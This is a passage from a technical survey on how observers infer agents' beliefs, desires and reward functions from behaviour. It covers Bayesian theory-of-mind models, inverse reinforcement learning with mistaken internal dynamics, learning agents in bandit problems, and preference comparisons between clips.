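Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting the desire ratings. If the student already knew what was behind the building, his walk there and back was pointless and no longer evidence that he wanted Mexican food.

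The movement rule matched the belief ratings about as well as the joint model did, so those ratings alone do not show that people reason about the student's plans. But the rule did worst on the desire ratings, and Baker and colleagues had to fit its ten weights to the ratings it was meant to predict. In a second experiment, 176 people were told the agent's favourite foods and used its search path to infer where three food carts were. The joint model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their judgments, compared with 0.61 for the rule.

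Baker and colleagues use "joint inference" to mean only that conclusions about belief and desire constrain each other. People need not consider every combination at once. They might guess the desires first, use them to infer the initial beliefs, and then revise both. Baker and colleagues also warn that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, the model could correctly describe people's intuitions about behavior even where those intuitions are wrong.

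### Statements about beliefs

Researchers can use the same posterior to judge a statement such as "she thinks the key is in box 2". In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) had people watch a player collect keys from closed boxes to reach one of four gems. Their program gives a weight to every combination of a goal and beliefs about where the keys are. After each move, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a player with that goal and those beliefs would have made the move. A statement's score is the share of the total weight on combinations in which the statement is true.

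In that experiment the player always knew where the keys were. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), by the same group, drops this assumption, so the player can be unsure or mistaken. A language model translates each English sentence into a condition on the player's probabilities. For example, "believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. (Ying and colleagues chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings.)

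In one scenario the player walks away from box 3, which raises the score of "the player believes that box 3 is empty". When the player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, the score falls. The score of the corresponding statement about the player's initial belief falls less, because the player may have thought at first that box 3 was merely the less likely place.

Nearly 200 people rated such statements, and the model's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.76. The correlation was 0.10 for a version that assumed the player's beliefs were true, and at most 0.52 for GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, when it judged the statements directly.

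### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

In all this work, researchers wrote the list of possible beliefs and goals by hand, which is feasible for a grid with three restaurants but not for an ordinary kitchen. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to generate the list instead.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LIRAS. A language model reads the instructions and pictures and writes formal code for the world's rules and for what the agent might believe and want. A conventional Bayesian program then computes the posterior over the agent's beliefs and preferences.

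On Baker's food-truck scenarios, LIRAS's ratings correlated with people's at 0.80 for belief and 0.75 for desire. When the same language model wrote the code but then answered the questions itself, the correlations dropped to 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, without LIRAS, reached 0.52 and 0.45. These models date from early 2025, so the gap may well be smaller for current ones. LIRAS also needed explicit instructions, such as that agents cannot walk through buildings.

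*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also selects which mental states to include in its model. The program starts with as few mental states as possible. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another, such as a goal or a belief, or looks further back in the story. In one example, a florist sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The initial model leaves out the florist's actions and gives even odds on whether she thinks the roses are fresh. Adding her goal and her actions lets the program use the fact that she starts arranging the bouquet as evidence about her belief. On five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 81%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it ran on, and 83% for a version in which researchers specified the mental states by hand.

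AutoToM consults the language model many times for each question, which is too slow for a household assistant. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead train a small language model to list hypotheses and their probabilities in one go. No one has to label what people were really thinking. If the model proposes hypotheses mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, its training reward is

Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions|mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

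For a given list of hypotheses, this is largest when the qᵢ equal the Bayesian posterior over that list. The final term penalises putting all the probability on one hypothesis. In simulated households, an assistant guided by this model sped up the user's tasks by 19.1%. The gain was 5.2% without the final term and 10.3% with only one hypothesis at a time. In a trial with 12 people, the gain was 19.7%. These tasks required the assistant to infer the user's goal, so they are a weak test of whether it can recognise a false belief.

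Keeping several hypotheses matters even more when different combinations of belief and preference can explain the same actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a planner that selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. In the café example, it would arbitrarily pick one of two equally good explanations and discard the other.

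Other systems use language models for different parts of the calculation. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compare the predictions with what the person did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to generate the alternatives someone could have chosen, and infers the person's desires, beliefs about the physical world, and beliefs about social relationships.

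When a language model estimates how probable an action is, it also supplies the planner. Evans and colleagues wrote out their planner in a few lines, so readers can check it for faults. A language model's planner is whatever the model learned in training about how people behave, which may be more realistic but is much harder to inspect.

### Priors, biases and cost

An observer using any of these methods has to decide how likely various false beliefs were to begin with. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors and treated beliefs and utilities as independent. Baker and colleagues also used roughly uniform priors. A uniform prior treats a wild misconception as just as likely as an accurate belief. Assuming independence gives no extra weight to wishful thinking, in which wanting noodles makes someone surer that the shop is open.

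When two explanations fit the observed actions equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior. Suppose the café observer knows that A is open a quarter of the time, and starts out 90% sure that the agent knows it too. After the same 15 days, the probability that u is 8 is 88% instead of 49.5%. More days of the same kind would not reduce the influence of the prior, because both remaining explanations predict every choice equally well.

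Results can also depend on what a uniform prior is uniform over. Ying and colleagues tried one prior that gave every arrangement of keys equal probability and another that gave each statement an even chance of being true. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.86 with the first prior and 0.92 with the second. "A red key is in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key is in box 1", so it starts with a higher probability under the first prior. People seem to have rated the evidence for a statement and ignored this difference in starting probability.

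The observer also has to decide how many biases to allow for. Each one adds ways to explain the same action, but Bayesian inference partly compensates by averaging over all the possible settings of an explanation. Temptation as an explanation scored low in the second experiment of Evans and colleagues because it accounts for a stop for donuts only within a narrow range of utilities. The agent must like the Vegetarian Cafe enough to set out for it, but not so much that it walks past the donuts. The explanation fails at most other settings, which lowers its average.

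The amount of computation required limits both decisions. In the restaurant grid, three kinds of food with two utilities each give six unknown numbers. If each can take five values, and there are five possible beliefs about the Noodle Shop, five discount rates, five noise levels and three types of agent, the program must compute a plan for each of nearly six million candidate agents. The number of possible beliefs grows especially fast. To keep the calculation exact, the model of mistaken players uses only probabilities that are multiples of one third. With ten possible arrangements of keys, that gives 220 possible beliefs, whereas multiples of one tenth would give 92,378.

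Language models reduce this computation by proposing only a few plausible explanations. AutoToM reduces it further by discarding unlikely ones early. Without that step, it used 53% more text for about the same accuracy. But a short list can omit the true explanation, and the posterior probabilities still add up to 100% when it does.

### When the true explanation is missing

If the candidate explanations do not include the true one, the calculation shifts probability to those that predict the most similar actions, and these often have the wrong utilities. Suppose the café observer wrongly assumes that the agent knows the true chance, 25%. After 15 days, the observer is 98% sure that u is 8, when it is really 2. After 30 days at the same rate, the observer is 99.96% sure. The observer is attributing the effects of the agent's false belief to its utility, so more data make the observer surer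 of the wrong answer.

The observer would find no sign of error in the café record, but other cases can contain one. If a model needs a lot of noise to explain an agent's actions, it may be missing something systematic in the agent's behavior. For example, when Evans and colleagues removed temptation from their model, it inferred from the three episodes that the agent preferred donuts. It could explain the visit to the Vegetarian Cafe only as noise, so its predictions of later choices became vague.

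A list can also include goals that are too broad. In MindZero's household tasks, a goal that includes every item in the kitchen fits almost any action, so it scores well when judged on the observed actions alone. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by having a language model judge in advance how plausible each goal is. Without that check, the time saved fell from 19.1% to 17.0%.

Selecting hypotheses automatically does not necessarily solve the problem. AutoToM scores a model by how certain its answer is, minus a penalty for each mental state it includes. In the café example, this rule would favour the model without false beliefs, which gives one answer 98% probability, over the model that allows them, whose probability is split evenly. The search would stop before testing whether the agent might be wrong about A. One precaution is to add the possibility of a false belief even when the simpler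 model gives a confident answer, and see whether the inferred utility changes. In the café, the probability that u is 8 would fall from 98% to 49.5%.

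## Learning an agent's model of the world and how it updates

An agent can know exactly what state the world is in and still be wrong about what its own actions will do. A driver who brakes too late on an icy road may see the road clearly but expect the car to stop sooner than it does. The agents in the restaurant and food-truck scenarios could be wrong about what was open or where a truck was parked, but they knew how their movements would change their position, and they updated their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. An observer who drops these assumptions must also infer the agent's internal dynamics, meaning how it expects its actions to change the world, and how it updates its beliefs.

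### Fitting the rules the agent believes in

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's internal dynamics, the rules she believes the world follows, from her choices. The usual way to learn dynamics, from records of states, actions and the states that followed, doesn't work here because such records show where a car stopped, not where the driver thought it would stop. Reddy, Dragan and Levine assume that the person plans well under the rules she believes in, and search for rules that would make her actions sensible. They do this on tasks whose rewards they already know, then hold the inferred rules fixed and use them to infer her rewards on new tasks.

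A one-step example shows why this helps. A darts player can take a guaranteed prize worth 1 to her or try a difficult throw for a prize that the observer knows she values at 4. She tries the throw 73% of the time. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the throw's expected value to her must be 2, so she thinks she hits half the time. Her real hit rate is a quarter. Now a new prize of unknown worth u replaces the old one, and she tries the throw 88% of the time. Its expected value to her must now be 3, so 0.5u = 3 and u = 6. An observer who assumed that she knew her real hit rate would have solved 0.25u = 3 and got 12. This error would also affect the observer's estimate of her corrected preference. If she learned her real hit rate, she would try the throw 62% of the time, but the observer would predict 88%.

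When actions have long-term consequences, the observer needs a value for each action that includes what comes later. Write Q(s,a) for the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Boltzmann choice makes the probability of each action proportional to exp Q(s,a). The values have to satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which also appears in economists' models of dynamic choice, as Rawat and Rust show:

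Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

The first formula sums over next states s′, and the second sums over actions. T is the internal dynamics, R is the reward, and V(s) is a smoothed version of the value of the best action in s. The equation requires an action's value to equal the value of what the agent thinks it will lead to.

Reddy and colleagues give each training task i its own known reward Rᵢ and its own unknown values Qᵢ, but use the same T for all of them. The soft Bellman error measures how far the values are from satisfying the equation:

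δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σ T(s′|s,a) · [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γ·Vᵢ(s′)]

Ideally this error would be zero for every task, state and action. That constraint is hard to impose exactly, so their method, inverse soft Q-learning, penalises violations instead. It adjusts T and all the Qᵢ together to minimise

−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

Here πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that Boltzmann choice gives to action a in task i. The first sum covers the actions the person took, and it is small when the values predict those actions well. The second covers all states and actions, and it is small when the values follow from a single set of rules. Without the second sum, the Qᵢ could just reproduce the person's actions, and T could be anything. ρ sets how heavily violations of the single-set-of-rules requirement are weighted.

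### Why one task is not enough

An observer who knows the agent's reward still can't determine its beliefs from a single task. Suppose someone on a grid presses Up when the target is in the top row. She may think that Up moves her one square north, or that it takes her straight to the target. Pressing Up makes sense under either belief. Reddy and colleagues point out that the fitted dynamics can therefore reduce to a rule that actions always lead to the best possible next state for that task.

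More tasks help because her beliefs about what each action does have to be the same in all of them. If she also presses Up from the same square when the target is elsewhere in the top row, she can't believe that Up leads straight to both targets. Richens and colleagues note the parallel with reward inference, which needs several environments.

An observer can also vary the environment while the agent's goal stays fixed. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about an agent with a known utility function, whose environment is changed in many local ways, such as fixing the value of a variable or hiding some of the agent's observations. If the agent knows about each change and always responds with a near-optimal policy, an observer can use its policies to infer an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues,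 this one does not cover an agent with badly false beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is a prior that ties the believed dynamics to the real ones. They assume that the person may be confused about which action does what, but doesn't expect anything that no action could achieve:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ T_real(s′|s,a_int) · f(a_int|s,a)

The sum is over the actions a_int that she might have meant, and f gives the probability that she meant a_int when she chose a. This assumption allows for someone who presses Left to move down, but not for someone who expects to jump across the grid. It also leaves much less to estimate. On a grid of 49 squares with four actions, a full table of believed dynamics has 9,604 entries, while a table for f has 784.

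### Scrambled keys and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues tested these remedies on a 7-by-7 grid with 49 tasks, one for each possible target square. They simulated two users who were confused about the arrow keys, one in the same way everywhere and the other in a way that depended on its position, and recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task. For both users, the fitted dynamics became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The prior helped when the confusion was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied by position.

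In another simulation, the arrow keys controlled the acceleration of a moving point, but the user believed that the keys controlled its velocity and that there was no inertia. The method correctly recovered the user's false beliefs about the physics. It had to estimate only eight numbers and used all 49 training tasks.

In the test most relevant to preferences, which used the grid again, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method assumed that the user understood the keys and inferred the wrong rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations. The method inferred accurate rewards once Reddy and colleagues gave it the user's internal dynamics, which they had learned on other tasks.

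They then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants to guard against simple practice effects. Of the seven adjustable physics settings, game speed mattered most. A slower speed than the real one explained people's actions better, as if they had underestimated the forces on the spacecraft.

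The assistant used this finding to change what the controls did. When a player pressed a key, it computed where she expected to go under the slower physics, then took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Success rates rose and crash rates fell (both p < 0.0001). Players' average speed fell by 30%, and they went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

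These results show that the inferred physics was useful, but they are weaker evidence that players believed in it. Nobody knows the players' true internal dynamics, and the study compared assistance only with no assistance. An assistant that slowed the spacecraft for some other reason might also have helped. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too hard to compute. Such a player would produce the same record as one with a false belief, but telling her the true game speed would not change how she played.

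The method also assumes that the person's internal dynamics stay the same, and that the observer knows the real dynamics or can learn them separately. The models fitted in the continuous tasks were small, and Reddy and colleagues expected larger ones to need stronger prior assumptions than those they had tried.

### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Tasks with known rewards are not always available. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had earlier posed the problem without them. Their method looks for three things at once: the reward R, the dynamics P_A that the agent believes in, and the real dynamics P. It chooses them to maximise

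Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s′|s,a)]

The sum is over the recorded steps. The agent's policy π depends on R and P_A, while what happens after an action depends only on P.

Although this formulation allows for false beliefs, Herman and colleagues' experiment did not include any. A simulated traveller crossed a map based on satellite images, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The traveller knew these odds, so they set P_A equal to P. This let them learn about the terrain from the traveller's choices as well as from recorded moves. For example, a detour around a forest is evidence that forest is hard to cross, even if no recorded move enters it. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than its rivals to fit well, but this advantage came from assuming that the traveller's beliefs were true.

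Without that assumption, the method has to estimate how much of a choice is due to reward and how much to belief. Reddy and colleagues tried a version that estimated rewards and internal dynamics together on their grid with scrambled keys. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the dynamics from known rewards first. They relate the result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the ambiguity through a prior on how accurate the agent's model is. They maximise the average over recorded steps of

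log π(a|s) + λ · log T(s′|s,a)

The policy π is again the one that suits the estimated reward and internal dynamics T. The last term favors internal dynamics that predict what really happened. The agent can have almost any beliefs if λ is close to zero, but they have to match the record if λ is very large.

When λ is small, the method does not reliably distinguish what Wei and colleagues call "truly high reward" from "falsely optimistic dynamics". They show this on a 5-by-5 grid where an expert walks from the bottom left corner to its only goal, the top right corner. The table gives the probability each method assigned to that corner being the goal; the correct value is 1.

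| Method | Probability assigned to the true goal |
| --- | --- |
| Weak prior on accurate beliefs (λ = 0.001) | 0.21 |
| Moderate prior (λ = 0.5) | 0.43 |
| Strong prior (λ = 10) | 0.41 |
| Estimate the dynamics from the record, then the reward | 0.36 |

With the weak prior, the method also assigned substantial probability to squares far from the corner. The grid does not allow diagonal moves, but the inferred agent believed it could make them, mostly towards the goal.

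The expert in this example did know the rules, so a prior in favour of accurate beliefs was bound to help. An agent that really believed in diagonal shortcuts would be harder to model, because a large λ would force its inferred beliefs to be true and the effects of its mistake would be attributed to its reward, as happened with rational expectations in the café example. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted policies that still work when data are scarce, and on simulated robots the two versions of their method beat the other methods in six of nine settings. They left the search for priors that suit people with biased beliefs to future work.

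The problem is still open in 2026. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers the rewards of several interacting agents by first estimating their beliefs from observed behaviour and then inferring each agent's reward given those beliefs. The paper calls inferring an agent's beliefs and reward jointly an important next step.

An observer who can't narrow an agent's possible beliefs down to one set can still look for what the candidates have in common. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every world model compatible with the agent's behaviour and works out which actions the agent might take if circumstances changed. If every model leads to the same action, the observer can predict what the agent will do without knowing which model it has.

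### How a forager updates its beliefs

False beliefs about how the world works also distort beliefs about its current state. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) studies this with a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether that box holds food. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one.

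The animal can't see the food, so it keeps a probability b(s) for each possible state. After it takes action a and observes o, it updates that probability by

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) · Σ P(s′|s,a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation, and the term in front adjusts that probability for what the animal saw. Both come from the animal's own model of the task, which may be wrong.

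In Wu and colleagues' simulation, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 per step when the box is empty and disappears with probability 0.05 per step when it is full. The animal thinks these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose it has just emptied the box and then ignores the coloured light. After three steps, it believes there is a 44% chance that food is back, but the true chance is 37%. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its belief about the box is false because its beliefs about the rates are false.

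The observer sees what the animal sees and does, but not its beliefs, the rates it assumes, or how much it dislikes walking and pressing the button. Wu and colleagues infer all of these using expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess about the rates and dislikes, they work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. Then they adjust the guess so that those beliefs better explain its actions, and repeat both steps until the fit stops improving.

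After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the animal's true parameters, and the inferred beliefs closely followed its actual ones. The remaining errors offset one another. The fitted model had food appearing more often and disappearing less often than the animal assumed, which would make opening a box more attractive. But it also overestimated the animal's dislike of pressing the button, so part of a belief was misrepresented as a preference.

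A second simulated animal with the fitted parameters chose each action about as often as the original did, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between button presses, so its behaviour would not have revealed the error. Wu and colleagues expected more data to reduce the error. They also assumed that both they and the animal knew the structure of the task and that only the numbers were uncertain. The method can test for a mistaken belief about the structure, such as a superstition that the two boxes fill up together, but only if the observer has included that possibility.

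This first version had to divide the animal's beliefs into a limited number of levels. Wei and colleagues describe how Kwon and colleagues extended it to continuous settings in 2020. The extended method trains one policy across many environments with known parameters, then uses that policy to find the parameters that fit a particular agent.

### When exploration looks like preference

Wu and colleagues' animal never notices that its assumed rates are wrong. Most real agents learn from experience, and while learning, they may choose an option to find out about it.

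Suppose a diner moves to a town with two cafés, B and N. She knows that a meal at B is worth 1 to her. At N, a good meal is worth 2 and a bad one 0, and she thinks both are equally likely. She therefore expects a meal at N to be worth 1 as well, but she can learn something new only at N, so she eats there for five days. One of the five meals is good, which happens to match the true rate. From then on she values a meal at N at 0.4 and follows Boltzmann choice, so she eats there on 35% of days.

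An observer who assumes the agent always knew N's value would estimate that value by adding the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing N to the value of B. The table shows the results.

| Days observed | Visits to N | Inferred worth of N | What she now thinks it is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 5 | 1.92 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| 105 | 40 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

After a week, the observer thinks she likes N almost twice as much as B, although she has already decided she prefers B. Further data reduce the error, but this takes months. An observer who knew that the first five visits were a trial could leave them out and estimate 0.38 from the next 20 days.

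Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of mistake in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In a bandit problem, someone chooses among several options that give rewards at unknown rates. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. The simulated person in the study chose among four arms and learned about them by trying them. The observer saw which arms she chose, but not whether they gave a reward.

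Chan and colleagues compared two observers after a learner had made only five choices. One observer knew how she was learning, while the other assumed that she already knew the best arm and occasionally chose a different one by mistake. In the table, a score of zero means that the observer's estimate of the payoff rates is no better than the starting guess, and higher scores are better.

| How the person learns | Observer who models the learning | Observer who assumes she already knows |
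| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually picks the arm with the best record so far | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Stays after a payoff and switches after a failure | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Favours promising but uncertain arms, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Balances exploration and payoff almost optimally | 0.94 | 0.20 |

In three of the five cases, the observer who ignored learning would have done better not to watch at all.

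A learner's mistakes can also last, unlike random slips, which average out. Chan and colleagues consider a person who always asks for the arm that has paid best so far, and an assistant that always pulls the arm she has asked for most. If the better arm pays badly at first, she may switch to the worse one, and they prove that in some such problems the pair can then remain stuck on it for ever. The record would show a steady preference based on an uncorrected false belief.

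### What a learner can reveal

A person who is still learning can reveal more than one who already knows the facts. Someone who stays with a bandit arm after a payoff and leaves it after a failure gambles poorly, because she keeps returning to bad arms. But an observer can infer from each choice whether the previous one paid. In a 50-round simulation, an assistant that modeled this strategy reduced her losses, measured against always choosing the best arm, to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

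*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an even simpler case. Two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random, with equal chances. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't tell from her choices which fruit she likes. Suppose instead that she is still learning what the buttons do. The fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and after one press she takes the result as her estimate of that button's value. If that press produces a banana, she will press the same button again 73% of the time if she likes bananas and 27% of the time if she likes apples. Her false belief that the choice of button matters lets the observer infer which fruit she likes, much as the gambler's fallacy revealed a preference for blueberries.

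For this to work, the observer has to know how the agent updates. Giles and Chan tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learning agent, an observer who treated her as fully informed gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. An observer who knew she was learning could get one setting of her learning rule considerably wrong and still give the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

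Getting the person's whole learning strategy wrong is more dangerous. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, one person usually picked the arm with the best record. An assistant with the right model of her learning raised her total payoff over 50 rounds by 2.13. Her payoff fell by 2.18 when the assistant's model assumed she picked each arm in proportion to how likely she thought it was to be best, and by 3.95 when the model assumed she already knew the best arm. Both sets of results come from simulated people with simple learning rules, so they apply to real people only to the extent that real learning resembles one of these rules.

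There are also theoretical limits on what an observer can learn, however long the record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can find that learner's best option by predicting that it will repeat its last choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function. For example, a diner who eventually goes to B every day might value N at 0.9 or at −5.

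An observer can do better if the learner keeps making Boltzmann choices and its estimates converge on the truth fast enough. The learner's long-run choice shares then show how much it values each option, up to a constant that the observer has to fix by convention. The proof uses essentially the same calculation as the diner's table, where the inferred worth of N slowly approached 0.4. The guarantee requires the learner to discover the truth eventually, so it does not cover someone who gives up on an option after a misleading start.

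### Tracing beliefs over time

An observer interested in how an agent's beliefs change can try to reconstruct the changes step by step. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) does this for doctors who allocate livers for transplant. The doctors' decisions have changed over the decades, along with medical knowledge. The records list the patients, the organs and who received them, but not how good the doctors judged each outcome to be.

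The model assumes that the value of an allocation is a weighted sum of features of the patient and the organ. Doctors don't know the true weights, so they start with a best guess and a degree of uncertainty about it, and revise both after each outcome. With a single feature of size x, a current guess μ with variance v, and an outcome r with noise variance σ², the new values are

1/v′ = 1/v + x²/σ² and μ′ = v′ · (μ/v + r·x/σ²)

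For example, a doctor who starts with a guess of 0 and a variance of 1, and then sees an outcome of 2 with x = 1 and σ² = 1, moves her guess to 1 and halves her variance. A doctor who was more confident in her starting guess would change it less. The observer has to infer both the outcomes and the beliefs, and does so by alternating between estimating these and estimating the weights until they fit the recorded decisions. Hüyük and colleagues also offer a version that assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly. *IBCB* (2024) later recast learning from a history of decisions as a simpler optimisation problem for agents that update in batches.

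Hüyük and colleagues distinguish the true weights, which describe what the doctors ought to pursue, from the sequence of beliefs, which describes what they appear to pursue at each point. A hospital could use the sequence to check whether a new guideline had changed what doctors take into account. But the true weights stay fixed in this model, so every lasting change in behaviour counts as learning. If doctors came to care more about fairness between patients, for example, this would appear in the model as a change in their beliefs about what works.

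## Interpreting choices between unfinished courses of action

When someone says which of two recordings she prefers, her answer can still depend on her beliefs, even though she plans nothing and only has to judge what she sees. The recordings are usually short, and if a clip stops before the task is finished, she has to guess what would have happened next.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The car is damaged only in the second clip, yet the researchers expect most people to prefer that clip, because the car in the first is about to be wrecked.

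They also tested whether people judge this way. After learning the rules for a delivery van on a grid and what each event was worth, fifty people gave 1,812 preferences between short clips of the van. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward collected, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3). So their answers reflected what they expected to happen after the clip as well as what happened in it.

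### Three ways to score a clip

Learning from such comparisons under Boltzmann choice requires a formula for the score the judge gives each clip. Marklund and Van Roy compare three formulas for a clip that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T.

| Score | Formula | How it treats the future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) | Ignores it |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(sₜ,aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)] | Assumes the judge knows the best way to continue |
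| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(s_T) | Adds the judge's own estimate, right or wrong |

V\*(s) is the return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q\*(s,a) is the return if it takes action a first and then acts optimally. The advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues introduced this score with the sign reversed and called it regret. Regret predicted their volunteers' choices better than partial return did, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give an error of 0.69.

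If nothing is left to chance, most of the terms in the cumulative advantage cancel, leaving

Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀)

For two clips that start in the same state, the last term cancels as well. The score then has the same form as the bootstrapped return, except that V\* must be correct, while V can be whatever the judge believes. When chance affects the result, cumulative advantage measures the quality of the decisions rather than the outcome, which is what bootstrapped return measures. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a poor cumulative advantage but an excellent bootstrapped return.

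### The corridor that might wrap around

The calculations are easier if we treat Marklund and Van Roy's wrap-around grid as a corridor of eight cells, with treasure worth 10 in cell 8. Each step reduces the robot's total reward by 1, and a robot that reaches the treasure stays there with no further reduction. The robot starts in cell 2, then takes one step left to cell 1 in clip A and two steps right to cell 4 in clip B.

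Two judges both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. One knows that the corridor has solid ends. The other thinks that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 8.

| | Reward in the clip | Expected from the last cell, solid ends | Total | Expected from the last cell, wrap-around | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip A (ends in cell 1) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Clip B (ends in cell 4) | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

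The first judge picks B 88% of the time, and the second picks A 98% of the time. A judge who considered only the reward in the clips would favour A whatever she believed, because A has one fewer step.

Suppose a learner knows that the ends are solid and tries to infer what each judge wants. If it assumes partial return, it has to explain their choices by the steps themselves, so it concludes that the first judge likes steps to the right and the second likes steps to the left. Both conclusions are wrong, even though the first judge's beliefs are true.

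If the learner assumes cumulative advantage, it interprets the first judge correctly. But the second judge treats going left as the perfect decision even in cell 1, where the learner knows the robot would only push against a wall. To explain this, the learner must infer a reward that makes pushing against the wall at least as good as setting off for the treasure, and a robot trained on that reward may never set off.

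A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can use other comparisons to separate the two quantities. Suppose one clip goes straight from cell 2 to cell 1, and another goes from 2 to 3 and back before reaching 1. Both end in the same cell, so each judge's estimate of the future cancels. Each judge prefers the direct route 88% of the time, which implies a difference of 2 for two extra steps, or a reward of −1 per step. The learner can then return to clips A and B and subtract the rewards for the steps. The remainder is how much better each judge thinks it is to be in cell 1 than in cell 4, which is −3 for the first judge and +3 for the second. The judges have the same reward function but different beliefs.

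### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if the judge's preferences between lotteries over complete futures satisfy two axioms. A lottery over complete futures is a probability distribution over endless sequences of states and actions.

1. Some reward function expresses those preferences. She prefers one lottery to another when its expected return is higher, in the limit where later rewards count as much as earlier ones.
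2. She has some idea of how the future unfolds, made up of a policy π and dynamics P. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that starts with the first clip and continues according to π and P to the one that starts with the second.

The second axiom requires her to believe that where the agent starts has no effect on how often it visits each state in the long run, but π need not be a good policy and P need not be true.

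By the Alignment Theorem, some reward function r and value estimate V reproduce all her preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return. In any pair (r, V) that does so, r also expresses her preferences between complete futures, so a learner can recover those preferences by finding any such pair.

It may seem odd that a reward function inferred from belief-laden choices is free of the beliefs. The proof works by splitting the future into two parts. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so Marklund and Van Roy measure each reward against r̄, the long-run average per step that the judge expects. A clip and its imagined continuation are then worth

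Σ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − r̄] + V(s_T)

The judge's beliefs affect V, which the learner estimates separately, and r̄, which is a single number. Suppose she gives a reward of 1 for each step in a goal state and 0 for every other step. If she expects the robot to reach the goal and stay there, r̄ is 1, and the recovered rewards are 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. If she expects the robot to be there only half the time, r̄ is 0.5, and the recovered rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The two reward functions differ by 0.5 everywhere and rank all complete futures the same way.

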